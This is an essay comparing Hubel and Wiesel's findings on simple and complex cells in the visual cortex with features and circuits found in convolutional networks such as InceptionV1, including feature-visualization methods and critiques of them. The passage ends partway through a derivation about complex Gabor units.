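# The Hubel–Wiesel Hierarchy as a Guide to Circuits in Convolutional Networks

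## What Hubel and Wiesel found, and how a convolutional network resembles it

Between 1959 and 1968, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published papers on how single cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to patterns of light. They found cells that fire (send electrical impulses) when an edge or bar at a particular angle appears in a particular place, and others that fire for the same edge anywhere within a wider region. They proposed that the second kind of cell combines signals from the first. Later researchers extended this idea into a hierarchy that runs from edges through shapes to whole objects. Engineers drew on it when they designed convolutional neural networks, the programs that since about 2012 have allowed computers to recognize what a photograph shows. Designers fix a network's layout, but the network learns its features from examples. The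 design does not guarantee that those features will follow the hierarchy, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out whether they do.

### Recordings from single cells

Retinal ganglion cells carry signals from the eye to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, which sends them on to the primary visual cortex, also called V1, striate cortex or area 17. In 1953, Stephen Kuffler showed that a ganglion cell in the cat has a round receptive field, the part of the image that can affect the cell. Light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring suppresses it, or the reverse. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, dated the start of his collaboration with Wiesel to a meeting with Kuffler in a hospital cafeteria in Baltimore in the spring of 1958. By then Hubel had developed a tungsten electrode fine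 enough to record from a single cell.

Spots of light, which worked well on retinal cells, drew little response from the first cortical cells Hubel and Wiesel tested. The Scientist's *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain’s Visual Pathways to Light* recounts how, four hours into one recording, a nearly silent cell began to fire rapidly as they pulled a glass slide out of the projector. The cell was responding to the faint line of shadow that the edge of the glass cast across the cat's retina.

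Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded several hundred cells in twenty-four anaesthetized cats and studied forty-five of them closely, for two to nine hours each. They shone a small spot of light on one place after another and marked on paper where it raised the cell's firing rate and where it lowered it. The excitatory and inhibitory regions were long strips lying side by side, unlike the disc and ring found in the retina. One cell fired strongly when a slit of light one degree wide and eight degrees long was vertical on its central strip, but did not fire when the slit was horizontal, or when a round spot covered the whole field. The vertical slit filled the excitatory strip and missed the inhibitory flanks. The horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and more of the flanks, so the effects cancelled, as they did when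 the spot covered both regions.

The hierarchy dates from a larger study three years later. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cells from forty cats into two groups and called 233 of them simple. A simple cell's receptive field has the side-by-side strips described in the 1959 paper, and a map of those strips is usually enough to predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell will respond to a stimulus of any shape. Turning a slit more than 5 to 10 degrees from the best angle usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it, and the slit's position was just as critical.

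The other 70 cells, the complex cells, could not be mapped this way because small spots either had no effect or gave mixed responses all over the field. A complex cell responded to an edge or bar at one angle and stopped responding after a modest tilt, but the exact position of the edge or bar hardly mattered. One such cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere along a stretch of about 16 degrees. Another responded to a thin horizontal slit at any height within a field three degrees across, but not to a rectangle of light filling the entire lower half of the same field. A cell that simply added up the light in its field should have responded more strongly to the rectangle.

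### The wiring they proposed

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each simple cell receives excitatory input from several geniculate cells whose round centres lie along a straight line on the retina. A slit of light along that line drives all of these geniculate cells, while a slit across it drives only a few. They proposed that each complex cell receives excitatory input from several simple cells that have the same orientation and whose fields are staggered across a small region. An edge of that orientation anywhere in the region drives at least one of the simple cells, which tends to drive the complex cell too.

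Alignment makes the simple cell more selective than its inputs, since it requires an oriented stimulus where they respond to a round spot, while staggering makes the complex cell less selective than its inputs. Hubel and Wiesel remarked that this was the first stage of the visual pathway at which selectivity decreased. They suggested, explicitly as speculation, that this might help explain how an animal recognizes a form wherever it appears. The borders of a form would excite some combination of complex cells, and a small displacement would leave much of that combination unchanged. If those cells all projected to a single higher-order cell, it would respond to the form over a considerable range of positions and some range of sizes.

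Nobody had traced any of these connections. Hubel and Wiesel wrote that one would ideally determine the properties of a cortical cell and then examine the receptive field of every cell that feeds it, but the techniques of the day could not do this, so they relied on indirect evidence. The strips of a simple cell's field are about as wide as the centres of geniculate fields, as the alignment scheme requires. Cells that share an orientation also lie together in columns that run from the surface of the cortex to the white matter, so the cells thought to be connected are close together. Even so, Hubel and Wiesel called the two schemes "obviously tentative" and warned against taking them literally.

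In 1965 Hubel and Wiesel reported a third type of cell, the hypercomplex cell, in two neighbouring areas of the cat's cortex, 18 and 19. It responds to a line at the right angle only if the line is short enough. If the line extends past the end of the central region, the response drops, often to nothing. Such a cell could signal where a contour ends or changes direction.

Hubel and Wiesel then repeated the work in macaques, whose vision is much closer to human vision. *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex* (1968) reports 272 cells in V1, of which 25 were classed as definitely simple, 177 as complex and 53 as hypercomplex. In the cat, simple cells had outnumbered complex ones by more than three to one. These proportions are less certain than the existence of the types. Part of the difference is probably due to method, since simple cells in the monkey seem to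 be small and hard to isolate with an electrode, and some recordings stopped short of the layers where they are most common. The cat figures are also uncertain, because 117 of the 233 simple cells in the 1962 study were tested mainly with moving stimuli, and Hubel and Wiesel acknowledged that some of these might prove complex on further study.

The monkeys supplied a better argument for the order of the stages. Simple cells clustered in and near layer IV of the cortex, where the fibres from the geniculate arrive, and the layers above and below held mostly complex and hypercomplex cells. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of research on the columns, describes how this arrangement turned the wiring scheme into a feedforward model, with input at layer IV and output from the hypercomplex cells near the surface. Hubel and Wiesel were more guarded. They described the chain of convergence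 as "possibly over-simplified", and they knew that axons of all three types leave the cat's visual cortex, so simple and complex cells do more than feed hypercomplex ones. Only twelve of the 177 complex cells they recorded in monkeys were clearly selective for colour, a result they found disappointing.

### How a convolutional layer works

A digital image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. The computer lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products:

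y(u) = Σ w(v) · x(u + v)

Here u is the position of the patch, v runs over the cells of the filter, x is the image and w the weights.

One simple filter has three identical rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and +1. In a grey image where dark is 0 and light is 1, its weighted sum is 3 on a patch whose right-hand column is light and whose other two columns are dark. The sum is 0 on an evenly lit patch or one with a horizontal border, and −3 on the mirror image of the first patch. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number with zero, so the mirror-image edge gives no response. Before the ReLU, the network usually adds a learned constant, the bias, which shifts the sum and acts as a threshold.

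This filter behaves much like the simple cells that responded best to an edge. It responds to an edge at a particular angle and position, with the light on a particular side, and its output is zero under diffuse light. *Hierarchical Models of the Visual System* (Ricci and Serre, 2020) describes the standard model of a simple cell as the same weighted sum followed by the same kind of cut-off. The model is an idealization. In a 1978 experiment by Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst, included in the deep learning lecture *visual representation* (Avrithis, 2019), three of the four example cells added up light linearly, as a filter does, and one did not.

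The computer repeats the sum at every position with the same weights. The resulting grid of responses is called a channel, or feature map, and a layer with 64 filters has 64 channels. In research on circuits, a "unit" or "neuron" means one whole channel, including its responses at every position. Because the weights are the same everywhere, shifting the image shifts the responses by the same amount. Avrithis writes this as f(s(x)) = s(f(x)), where x is the image, s is the shift and f is the filter. This isn't guaranteed in the cortex, because each part of the visual field has its own cells with their own synapses. If vertical-edge cells recur all over V1, growth and experience have produced them separately in each place.

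Before pooling, the response to an edge moves along with the edge. Pooling, the counterpart of the complex cell, makes the response tolerate small movements. The computer divides a channel into small blocks of neighbouring positions and keeps only the largest value in each block (max pooling) or the average. An edge can then move a little within its block while the output stays nearly the same.

Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A filter in the second layer extends over all the channels of the first, so a unit there computes a weighted sum of several features at several neighbouring positions. Its receptive field is also larger. If the filters in both layers are three positions wide and three high, the second-layer unit depends on a patch of the image five pixels wide and five pixels high. Pooling between layers widens the field faster. After dozens of these steps,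 a single unit's output can depend on the entire image.

### From the neocognitron to InceptionV1

Ricci and Serre trace networks of this kind to a 1970 design by Marko and Giebel, but Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron (1980) followed the wiring scheme most faithfully. Fukushima alternated layers of S-cells, named after simple cells, with layers of C-cells, named after complex cells. An S-cell responds to a particular pattern among its inputs, and a C-cell responds when any of several S-cells for the same pattern, at slightly different positions, is active. The 1965 paper had divided hypercomplex cells into a lower and a higher order, and Fukushima went beyond the recordings by assuming that the higher-order cells relate to the lower-order ones as complex cells relate to simple ones. Under that assumption, the pair of S and C layers can be repeated indefinitely, with each stage responding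 to a more complicated pattern over a larger field and with more tolerance to shifts. The network formed its pattern detectors by self-organization, without labels.

Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories kept the local filters, the shared weights and the gradual loss of spatial resolution, but dropped the correspondence between layers and types of cell. From 1989 they trained such networks to read handwritten digits using backpropagation, a procedure that compares the network's answer with the correct label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight to reduce it. Each filter comes to detect whatever helps lower the error, so it may resemble a simple cell without having been designed to.

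HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published in 1999, returned to modelling the cortex. Ricci and Serre tentatively match its stages to V1, V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT), the areas on the route that serves object recognition. One of the model's two operations combines different features into a more complex one, and the other takes the maximum over similar features at different positions and sizes. Riesenhuber and Poggio set the early features by hand, so the original model lacked most of the learning that made LeCun's networks useful. According to Ricci and Serre, deep convolutional networks now predict recordings from these areas better than HMAX does, although physiology hardly constrained the networks' design.

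All these models leave out much of the visual system. Information runs through them in one direction, whereas in the cortex, connections from later areas to earlier ones generally outnumber those running the other way. Researchers also dispute how strictly the cortical areas form a hierarchy. The networks take in single still images, but Hubel and Wiesel found that movement was often the most effective stimulus and that both eyes influenced 84 per cent of their cat cells.

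Pooling also loses information about relative position, which Ricci and Serre illustrate with an example from Stuart Geman. In it, two complex cells pool over overlapping groups of simple cells for vertical bars. A continuous vertical line activates both complex cells. So does a line broken into two pieces, one slightly to the side of the other, because each piece still falls within the region that a complex cell pools over. Both lines produce the same outputs, so no later stage that depends on those outputs alone can distinguish them. Ricci and Serre think that more stages with many learned filters reduce the problem but don't wholly solve it.

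Most of the work on circuits in vision has concentrated on InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2014 and trained it to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, more than a hundred of which are breeds of dog. Its first three layers are conv2d0, which works directly on the pixels, conv2d1, whose filters cover a single position and only mix channels, and conv2d2, whose filters cover three by three positions. Nine "mixed" layers follow, beginning with mixed3a and mixed3b and ending with mixed5b. Each applies filters of several sizes in parallel, along with a pooling branch, and joins the results. The first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, contain 1,056 units.

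Circuit analysis tries to explain what a unit in a convolutional network responds to by examining the weights that connect it to features in the previous layer. A feature is a property of the image that a unit or a weighted combination of units responds to, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Circuit analysis is very nearly the experiment that Hubel and Wiesel described as ideal but out of reach, because researchers can inspect every input to every unit in a network.

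### Five separable claims

The term "Hubel–Wiesel hierarchy" usually refers to more than Hubel and Wiesel proposed. This broader picture includes five claims, some of which could be true of a network while others are false.

1. Oriented edges come first. This is Hubel and Wiesel's own claim: they took simple cells to be the first, or at least a very early, stage in what the cortex does with the signal from the geniculate.

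2. Tolerance to position comes from pooling similar units. This too is theirs, in the form of the staggered simple cells that feed a complex cell. It was an inference from the shapes of receptive fields.

3. Later features combine earlier ones. They proposed this as far as the hypercomplex cell and speculated about a cell for whole forms. On what happens beyond V1 Hubel and Wiesel wrote in 1968 that the use of its output was "far from clear". Fukushima, and later Riesenhuber and Poggio, extended the principle all the way up.

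4. One unit stands for one feature. The main source is the "neuron doctrine" that the British physiologist Horace Barlow put forward in 1972. Barlow argued that what a person perceives at any moment depends on a few active neurons out of a great many, that each of these stands for something about as complex as a word can name, and that a high firing rate means near certainty that the thing is there. Hubel and Wiesel did describe each cell by its most effective stimulus, which encourages the same view. They also saw the weakness of the habit. With complex cells they had to search for that stimulus by trial and error, and Hubel and Wiesel warned that one could easily over- or underestimate how complex it was.

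5. Recognition rests on the shape so assembled. This comes from later modelling, such as Irving Biederman's theory of 1987 that people recognize an object by the arrangement of simple volumes which they recover from its edges. The recordings of the 1960s came from anaesthetized animals that were not recognizing anything, and could not have settled the matter.

The claims also differ in how much we could learn about them from a network. Later features combine earlier ones in any layered network, because a layer has no other input. That claim is only interesting in a stronger form, which requires that a person can identify the features being combined and that the weights join them in an arrangement that makes sense, as when short curved segments lie end to end around a circle. Pooling is also part of InceptionV1's design, so the open question is whether learned weights add to the tolerance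 it provides. But nobody programs oriented edges into the network. Its weights start out random, so any oriented edges in its first layer come from training.

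## How the hierarchy shaped what researchers looked for

Researchers could see oriented edges in a network's first layer long before they could check what came next. They could display a first-layer filter's weights as a small picture because each weight belongs to a pixel, but they couldn't do the same for later layers. For years, the idea that later features combine earlier ones was therefore mostly an expectation. Some of the researchers who then found ways to look inside those layers already held that expectation and said so.

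### The first pictures of later layers

One early method of visualizing units was biased toward the hierarchy's prediction that later layers combine edges. In 2008 Lee, Ekanadham and Ng published a network as a model of V2, the cortical area after V1. To show what a second-layer unit responds to, they added together the first-layer filters with the strongest connections to it, weighted by those connections. Many of the sums looked like corners. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) objected that this method ignores the weaker connections and the non-linear step between the layers, and can be misleading. A picture made by adding edges together will also tend to look like a combination of edges, whatever the unit computes from them.

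Erhan and colleagues tried a method that assumes less. They searched for the image x that makes a unit's response h(x) as large as possible, while holding the overall strength of the image at a fixed value ρ:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

They applied it to two kinds of three-layer network, neither convolutional, trained without labels on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starting images, and most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. They also showed each unit's pattern to the other units in its layer and found that it mostly activated the unit it came from.

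In the network built from denoising auto-encoders, the first-layer filters for photographs resembled Gabor filters (sine waves under a bell-shaped window, the standard model of a simple cell). Some units in the second and third layers responded to corners, and some in the higher layers behaved like complex cells. Erhan and colleagues wrote that their results "confirm the intuitions that we had about the hierarchical representations". Their standard of confirmation was loose, since they judged the pictures by eye and had no objective measure for comparing visualization methods. The other network, a deep belief net, did not follow the expected order, because Gabor-like patterns appeared in its second layer rather than its first. On patches 20 pixels square, the search no longer converged on a single pattern.

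A single best image doesn't show how much a unit's preferred pattern can change before the unit stops responding. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made this objection in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* and worked from photographs instead, using an eight-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They picked one strong response in a layer, set every other response in that layer to zero and ran the network backwards to the pixels. At each pooling step, they put the value back where the maximum had occurred, a position they had recorded during the forward pass. They then removed negative values and applied the layer's filters in reverse. For a random subset of units, they published the reconstructions of the nine strongest responses beside the patches of photograph that had caused them.

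Zeiler and Fergus described corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dogs' faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varied poses in layer 5. They concluded that the pictures show the features are hierarchical. Because the units were chosen at random, the pictures are better evidence than hand-picked examples would be. But they acknowledged that each reconstruction resembles a piece of the original photograph, because the recorded positions come from that photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method failed to produce sharp, recognizable structure in the higher layers of a different network, and that it does not always work well without max pooling. This suggests the recorded positions supply some of the recognizable detail.

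Zeiler and Fergus checked their reconstructions independently by sliding a grey square across a photograph and measuring a layer-5 unit's response at each position. The response fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the unit's visualization. In one of the three photographs they presented, the strongest unit responded to lettering on a car, but the network's classification depended most on the wheel, so even a correctly identified feature may not be the one that decides the classification.

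### The edges-to-objects account

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) gave the hierarchy its standard wording in *Deep Learning*, a review for *Nature*. They wrote that the first layer typically detects edges at particular orientations and places. The second detects "motifs", which are arrangements of edges, and tolerates small changes in the edges' positions. The third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. They left out the textures that Zeiler and Fergus had reported in the third layer of their network.

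To support the account, LeCun and colleagues wrote that simple and complex cells had directly inspired the convolutional and pooling layers, and that the overall design resembled the sequence of areas from V1 to IT. They also argued that images themselves are hierarchical, since edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects, much as sounds in speech form syllables, words and sentences. The argument about images does not depend on Hubel and Wiesel's work, so it is hard to say how much of the expectation of a hierarchy came from studies of the cortex.

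Visualizations of learned features and the hierarchical account soon supported each other. In lecture slides on deep learning, LeCun used visualizations by Zeiler and Fergus to illustrate low-level, mid-level and high-level features. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post about InceptionV1, gave a slightly different sequence, in which the network uses edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts of objects. Later features still combine earlier ones in this sequence, but it gives less support to the claim that recognition depends on assembling shapes, because a unit can detect a texture without registering any object's outline.

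### How feature visualization works

The post accompanied an article in Distill, an online journal of machine learning. There, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, refined the search that Erhan and colleagues had introduced and published images for every channel of InceptionV1. In general form, the method looks for

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's response to image x, averaged over all positions. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets the penalty's weight. One common penalty, total variation, measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large in a noisy image.

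The search begins with random noise. The computer works out, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the score, and by how much. It then changes all the pixels a little in the favourable direction and repeats the calculation:

x(t+1) = x(t) + η∇[a(x(t)) − λR(x(t))]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists those effects for all the pixels, and η is the step size. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560 steps for each image.

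Without restraint, the search fills the image with fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Penalizing fine detail suppresses the noise but also discourages real edges. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used two other methods for most of their published images. Before each step, they randomly shifted the image by a few pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and rescaled it by up to five per cent, so that only patterns that survived these changes would build up. They also adjusted the strengths of the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels, and scaled the waves so that fine detail would not dominate. They could not tell whether this second method only sped up the search or also changed which image it found.

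One image may show only one of the things a unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimized several images at once and added a "diversity term" that rewards them for being different. For each image they computed a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is the product of the two channels' responses, summed over all positions p:

G(i,j) = Σ r(i,p) · r(j,p)

An entry is large when both channels respond strongly in the same places. To compare two images, they treated each table as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. The diversity term is minus the sum of these cosines over all pairs of images, so raising it makes the images less similar.

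The single optimized image for one unit in the layer mixed4a contained eyes and downward-curving edges. This suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head, an object part of the kind the hierarchical picture predicts. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges curving upwards. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. The dataset photographs that activated the unit most broadly supported this conclusion, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close to those of a dog's coat.

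A dataset photograph contains things that merely accompany the feature, such as the grass behind a dog, whereas optimization adds only what raises the score. But an optimized image may be unlike any input the network receives in use, and it shows only an extreme response. Photographs that excite the unit moderately can show what else affects it. The diversity term can also add unrelated details to optimized images, including eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

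### What the Circuits thread took from neuroscience

The Circuits thread, a series of articles that Distill published in 2020 and 2021, attempted to explain InceptionV1 unit by unit. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), presented three claims as speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

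The essay's documented debt to neuroscience is mainly in its testing methods. Olah and colleagues described three of their tests as classic methods from visual neuroscience, and their references include Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper. The first test collects dataset examples. The second uses synthetic drawings that isolate one property, such as curves of a chosen radius on a plain background. The third is the tuning curve, a plot of a unit's response as one property of the stimulus varies. Hubel and Wiesel had varied the angle of a slit of light in this way. Olah and colleagues thanked Brian Wandell, a vision scientist, for pressing them in 2019 on their failure to use tuning curves and on the importance of families of neurons. They said his criticism had made their work much stronger.

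The origin of their expectations is less clear. Distill introduced the thread by asking what would happen if someone took seriously "the original narrative of deep learning", in which each neuron builds more abstract features out of those in the preceding layer. That narrative is about networks, and none of the nineteen references in the 2017 article on feature visualization is a study of the visual cortex. Hubel and Wiesel may have shaped these expectations indirectly, through accounts such as the *Nature* review, but that is a presumption. By contrast, there is direct evidence that physiology influenced the design of the layers, Lee's model of V2 and the tests in the Circuits thread.

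The Circuits researchers also found things they did not expect. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had expected the connections between units to be messy but found orderly structure, often with symmetry. They had not anticipated high-low frequency detectors either, and these units confused them at first.

### How an expectation can mislead

Researchers who publish only the units they find easy to recognize will make a network look more orderly than it is. Choosing units at random, as Zeiler and Fergus did, guards against this, as does publishing every channel. A subtler bias comes from choosing methods that produce recognizable images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new penalties because earlier versions of the search had produced less recognizable images. Some constraint is necessary because unconstrained images are mostly noise, but a researcher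 who adjusts the penalties until familiar things appear cannot count their familiarity as strong evidence. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, calls the subjectivity of interpretation a major limitation of these methods, because researchers typically inspect and interpret their own pictures.

Calling a unit a "dog head detector" because dogs' heads excite it most can also mislead, since the name leaves out everything that excites the unit less strongly, for example to 70 per cent of its maximum.

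Synthetic stimuli are more precise, but the experimenter has to choose what to vary. A set of curves that differ in angle and radius can show which angle a unit prefers, but not that the unit also responds to a particular kind of fur, because none of the drawings contains fur. Hubel and Wiesel's breakthrough came from a stimulus they had not planned, the shadow of a glass slide.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, made the general case against relying on such intuitions. They argued that a vivid picture gives people a strong feeling of understanding even when the picture is inaccurate, and compared looking through visualizations to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they are inclined to see. In their view, pictures of single units encourage three assumptions, each of which needs its own test: that the picture represents the unit's behaviour,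 that the unit does a distinct part of the network's work, and that the unit is typical of the network.

An example from Ferenc Huszár shows how the image optimized to activate a unit can mislead researchers about what the unit detects. In the example, a neuron responds to static, in which every pixel varies at random around mid-grey. The search for its best image may return a plain grey square, because mid-grey is the most probable value for each pixel taken separately. A grey square looks nothing like static, so a researcher who saw only the optimized image would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects blank surfaces.

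Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of networks with random ones and found that several popular methods still produced almost the same maps. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all. Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that edges stand out to people, so a map that traces the outline of an object looks like a sensible explanation even when it has nothing to do with what the network learned. The result shows how easily researchers can accept a picture because it contains the edges and outlines they expected, though it does not show that feature visualization, a different method, fails in the same way.

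Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn each intuition into a hypothesis that could fail, state clearly which outcomes would count for and against it, and support it with measurements and controlled experiments on people. They counted work by Olah's group from 2017 to 2020 among studies that base their claims only on visualization or other qualitative evidence. This describes much of the 2017 article reasonably well. It fits *Zoom In* less well, because that essay describes tests with synthetic stimuli and predictions about weights, though it left most of the details to later articles.

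### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports a controlled experiment with the same network, InceptionV1, and the same visualization method. Participants saw reference images for one channel, followed by two new photographs, one that excited the channel strongly and one that hardly excited it at all. They had to say which was which. The references were either optimized images or photographs from ImageNet, and a third condition had no references. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct.

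In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 ± 4 per cent of the time with optimized images and 92 ± 2 per cent with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without reference images, they did little better than chance. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants replicated these findings and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one image of what excites the channel most, following the common practice of showing one picture per unit, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for an optimized image and 73 per cent for a photograph.

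So the optimized images do carry information about what a channel responds to, but photographs carried more, and this held in most layers. Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen channels with channels chosen for being easy to interpret, many of which came from the 2017 article. Participants did slightly better on the easy-to-interpret channels, but the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the suspicion that feature visualization works only on hand-picked units, although an experiment with ten people could easily miss a modest effect.

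Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. They took the two test photographs from the extremes of the channel's range because they wanted an upper bound on how helpful the images could be. The scores do not show whether people could predict moderate responses, which make up most of a unit's activity. Photographs may also have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. A correct choice also does not prove the participant has identified the feature. Someone who believes that the fur unit in mixed4a detects dogs' heads would still pick a photograph of a dog over one of a bridge.

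### The case for combining several kinds of evidence

Olah and colleagues proposed judging interpretability by the standards of natural science, though they knew that other researchers wanted to use benchmarks or user studies. Under their approach, a researcher makes a claim about a small part of a network, then looks for observations that would prove it false. A claim about a unit can therefore be correct even if the unit's optimized image is a poor guide for a newcomer, provided that other evidence supports the claim. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for curve detectors, some based on the units' responses and others on their weights. They conceded that these arguments did not completely rule out a response to some rare second stimulus.

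In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah showed how such evidence can narrow down what one unit in mixed4b detects. The photographs that excite the unit show dogs' heads, but a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector of some fur found only on heads, could respond strongly to the same photographs. The optimized image combines a snout, eyes and fur in one overall arrangement, which makes a head detector more likely.

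Evidence from the weights is less independent than it appears. Olah said that researchers must understand neurons before they can understand the weights connecting them. If they misname a unit, the mistake affects their reading of every circuit that includes it. An intervention avoids much of this problem because its outcome does not depend on the names. When Olah and his colleagues removed a unit for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right. They also used a short program to hand-set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, producing artificial curve detectors to compare with the learned ones.

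The other safeguard was to survey whole layers, which leaves researchers less room to choose familiar units. The Circuits researchers sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. They studied some units for months and others for only a few minutes, and they regarded many of the families as categories of convenience. Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the first five layers. By those figures, they understood only about a quarter of the units in the later layers, where the hierarchical picture predicts parts and whole objects.

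## Edge detectors and position-tolerant edge detectors

The Circuits researchers found close counterparts of simple and complex cells in the first two layers of InceptionV1. These layers can be used to test the hierarchy's first two claims, that oriented edge detection comes first and that pooling similar units produces tolerance to position. They are also the easiest layers to check, because few weights lie between their units and the pixels.

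### The Gabor formula

A Gabor filter is a grid of positive and negative weights generated by a formula. The model of visual cortex in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model of the primate ventral visual pathway* (2026) uses a bank of them in place of simple cells. The weight at position (x, y), measured from the centre of the filter, is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

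where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

The cosine produces parallel stripes of positive and negative weights, and the exponential is a bell-shaped window that fades them out away from the centre. The angle θ rotates the pattern, and at θ = 0 the stripes are vertical. The wavelength λ is the distance from one positive stripe to the next. The phase φ shifts the stripes within the window. At 0 degrees, a positive stripe lies in the centre with a negative one on each side, which matches a light bar. At 90 degrees, a positive and a negative stripe meet in the centre, which matches an edge. Adding 180 degrees to the phase reverses every sign, so the filter responds to dark where it previously responded to light.

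The remaining two parameters shape the window. σ sets its width, and γ, the aspect ratio, makes it longer along the stripes than across them when γ is below 1. Modellers often set σ through the bandwidth b, the range of stripe widths the filter responds to, counted in octaves (doublings):

σ = (λ/π) · √(ln 2 / 2) · (2^b + 1) / (2^b − 1)

For a bandwidth of one octave, σ is about 0.56λ. At phase 0, the window then reduces the two negative flanks to about 67 per cent of the central strength and the next positive stripes to about 21 per cent. The result looks much like the fields Hubel and Wiesel mapped in 1959, with one excitatory strip between two inhibitory ones.

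*Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex* (2016) calls the Gabor function a good linear model of simple cells and notes that other formulas are possible. Gabor functions also fit the filters of trained networks fairly well. *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs* reports a mean correlation of 0.89 between a network's first-layer filters and the Gabor functions fitted to them. That network had an extra filtering stage before the first layer, which left only sharply oriented filters in that layer. Without the extra stage, the layer also had round, unoriented filters.

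### The first layer of InceptionV1

The 64 filters of conv2d0 each cover seven by seven pixels. Most are Gabor filters or colour-contrast units, in roughly equal numbers. The Circuits researchers found mainly these two kinds in the first layer of every vision model they examined. A colour-contrast unit responds where one colour borders a nearly complementary one, such as blue beside yellow.

In InceptionV1 both kinds are less regular than in other models, and the researchers called them "messy". They thought this was probably because little of the gradient reached the early layers during training, since gradients can shrink as they pass back through a deep network. InceptionV1 predates the wide use of batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activity and makes deep networks easier to train. A later version of InceptionV1 with batch normalization has crisper filters, which fits this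 explanation, though the researchers said they had no way of knowing whether it was correct.

The first claim therefore holds for InceptionV1, although colour contrasts appear as early as edges do. The layer conv2d0 computes edges directly from pixels, whereas V1 receives signals that the retina and the geniculate have already processed. Freeman (2026) points out in *Making neural networks more neural* that the visual system separates cells that respond to increases in light from cells that respond to decreases, a division that artificial networks typically lack. When the two kinds of input converge on one cortical cell, its receptive field has two adjacent strips of opposite sign, a pattern that a Gabor function fits well.

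### How complex Gabor units work

A Gabor filter followed by a ReLU responds to an edge at some positions and misses it at others. If a pattern of stripes moves by half a wavelength, the filter's positive weights lie over the dark stripes, so the weighted sum becomes negative and the ReLU outputs zero. However, in InceptionV1 and other vision models, Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. When one filter has a negative sum, the other has a positive sum of the same size.

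Some units in the second layer, conv2d1, which the Circuits researchers named complex Gabor units, combine these pairs. Several Gabor filters of similar orientation excite each unit, including pairs with dark and light exchanged. Every conv2d1 filter covers a single position, so one weight connects any two channels, which makes the circuit unusually easy to read. The researchers call the arrangement a "union over cases" because the unit responds when any of several versions of a pattern is present.

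A grating of light and dark stripes, with the same orientation and wavelength as the filter, shows how far this tolerance extends. If the grating shifts by δ degrees, where 360 degrees is one full wavelength, the filter's weighted sum is a = cos δ, as a fraction of its maximum. Its partner's sum is −a, so together they give

ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) = |a|

A second pair, whose stripes are shifted a quarter of a cycle from the first pair's, has the sum b = sin δ and contributes |b|.

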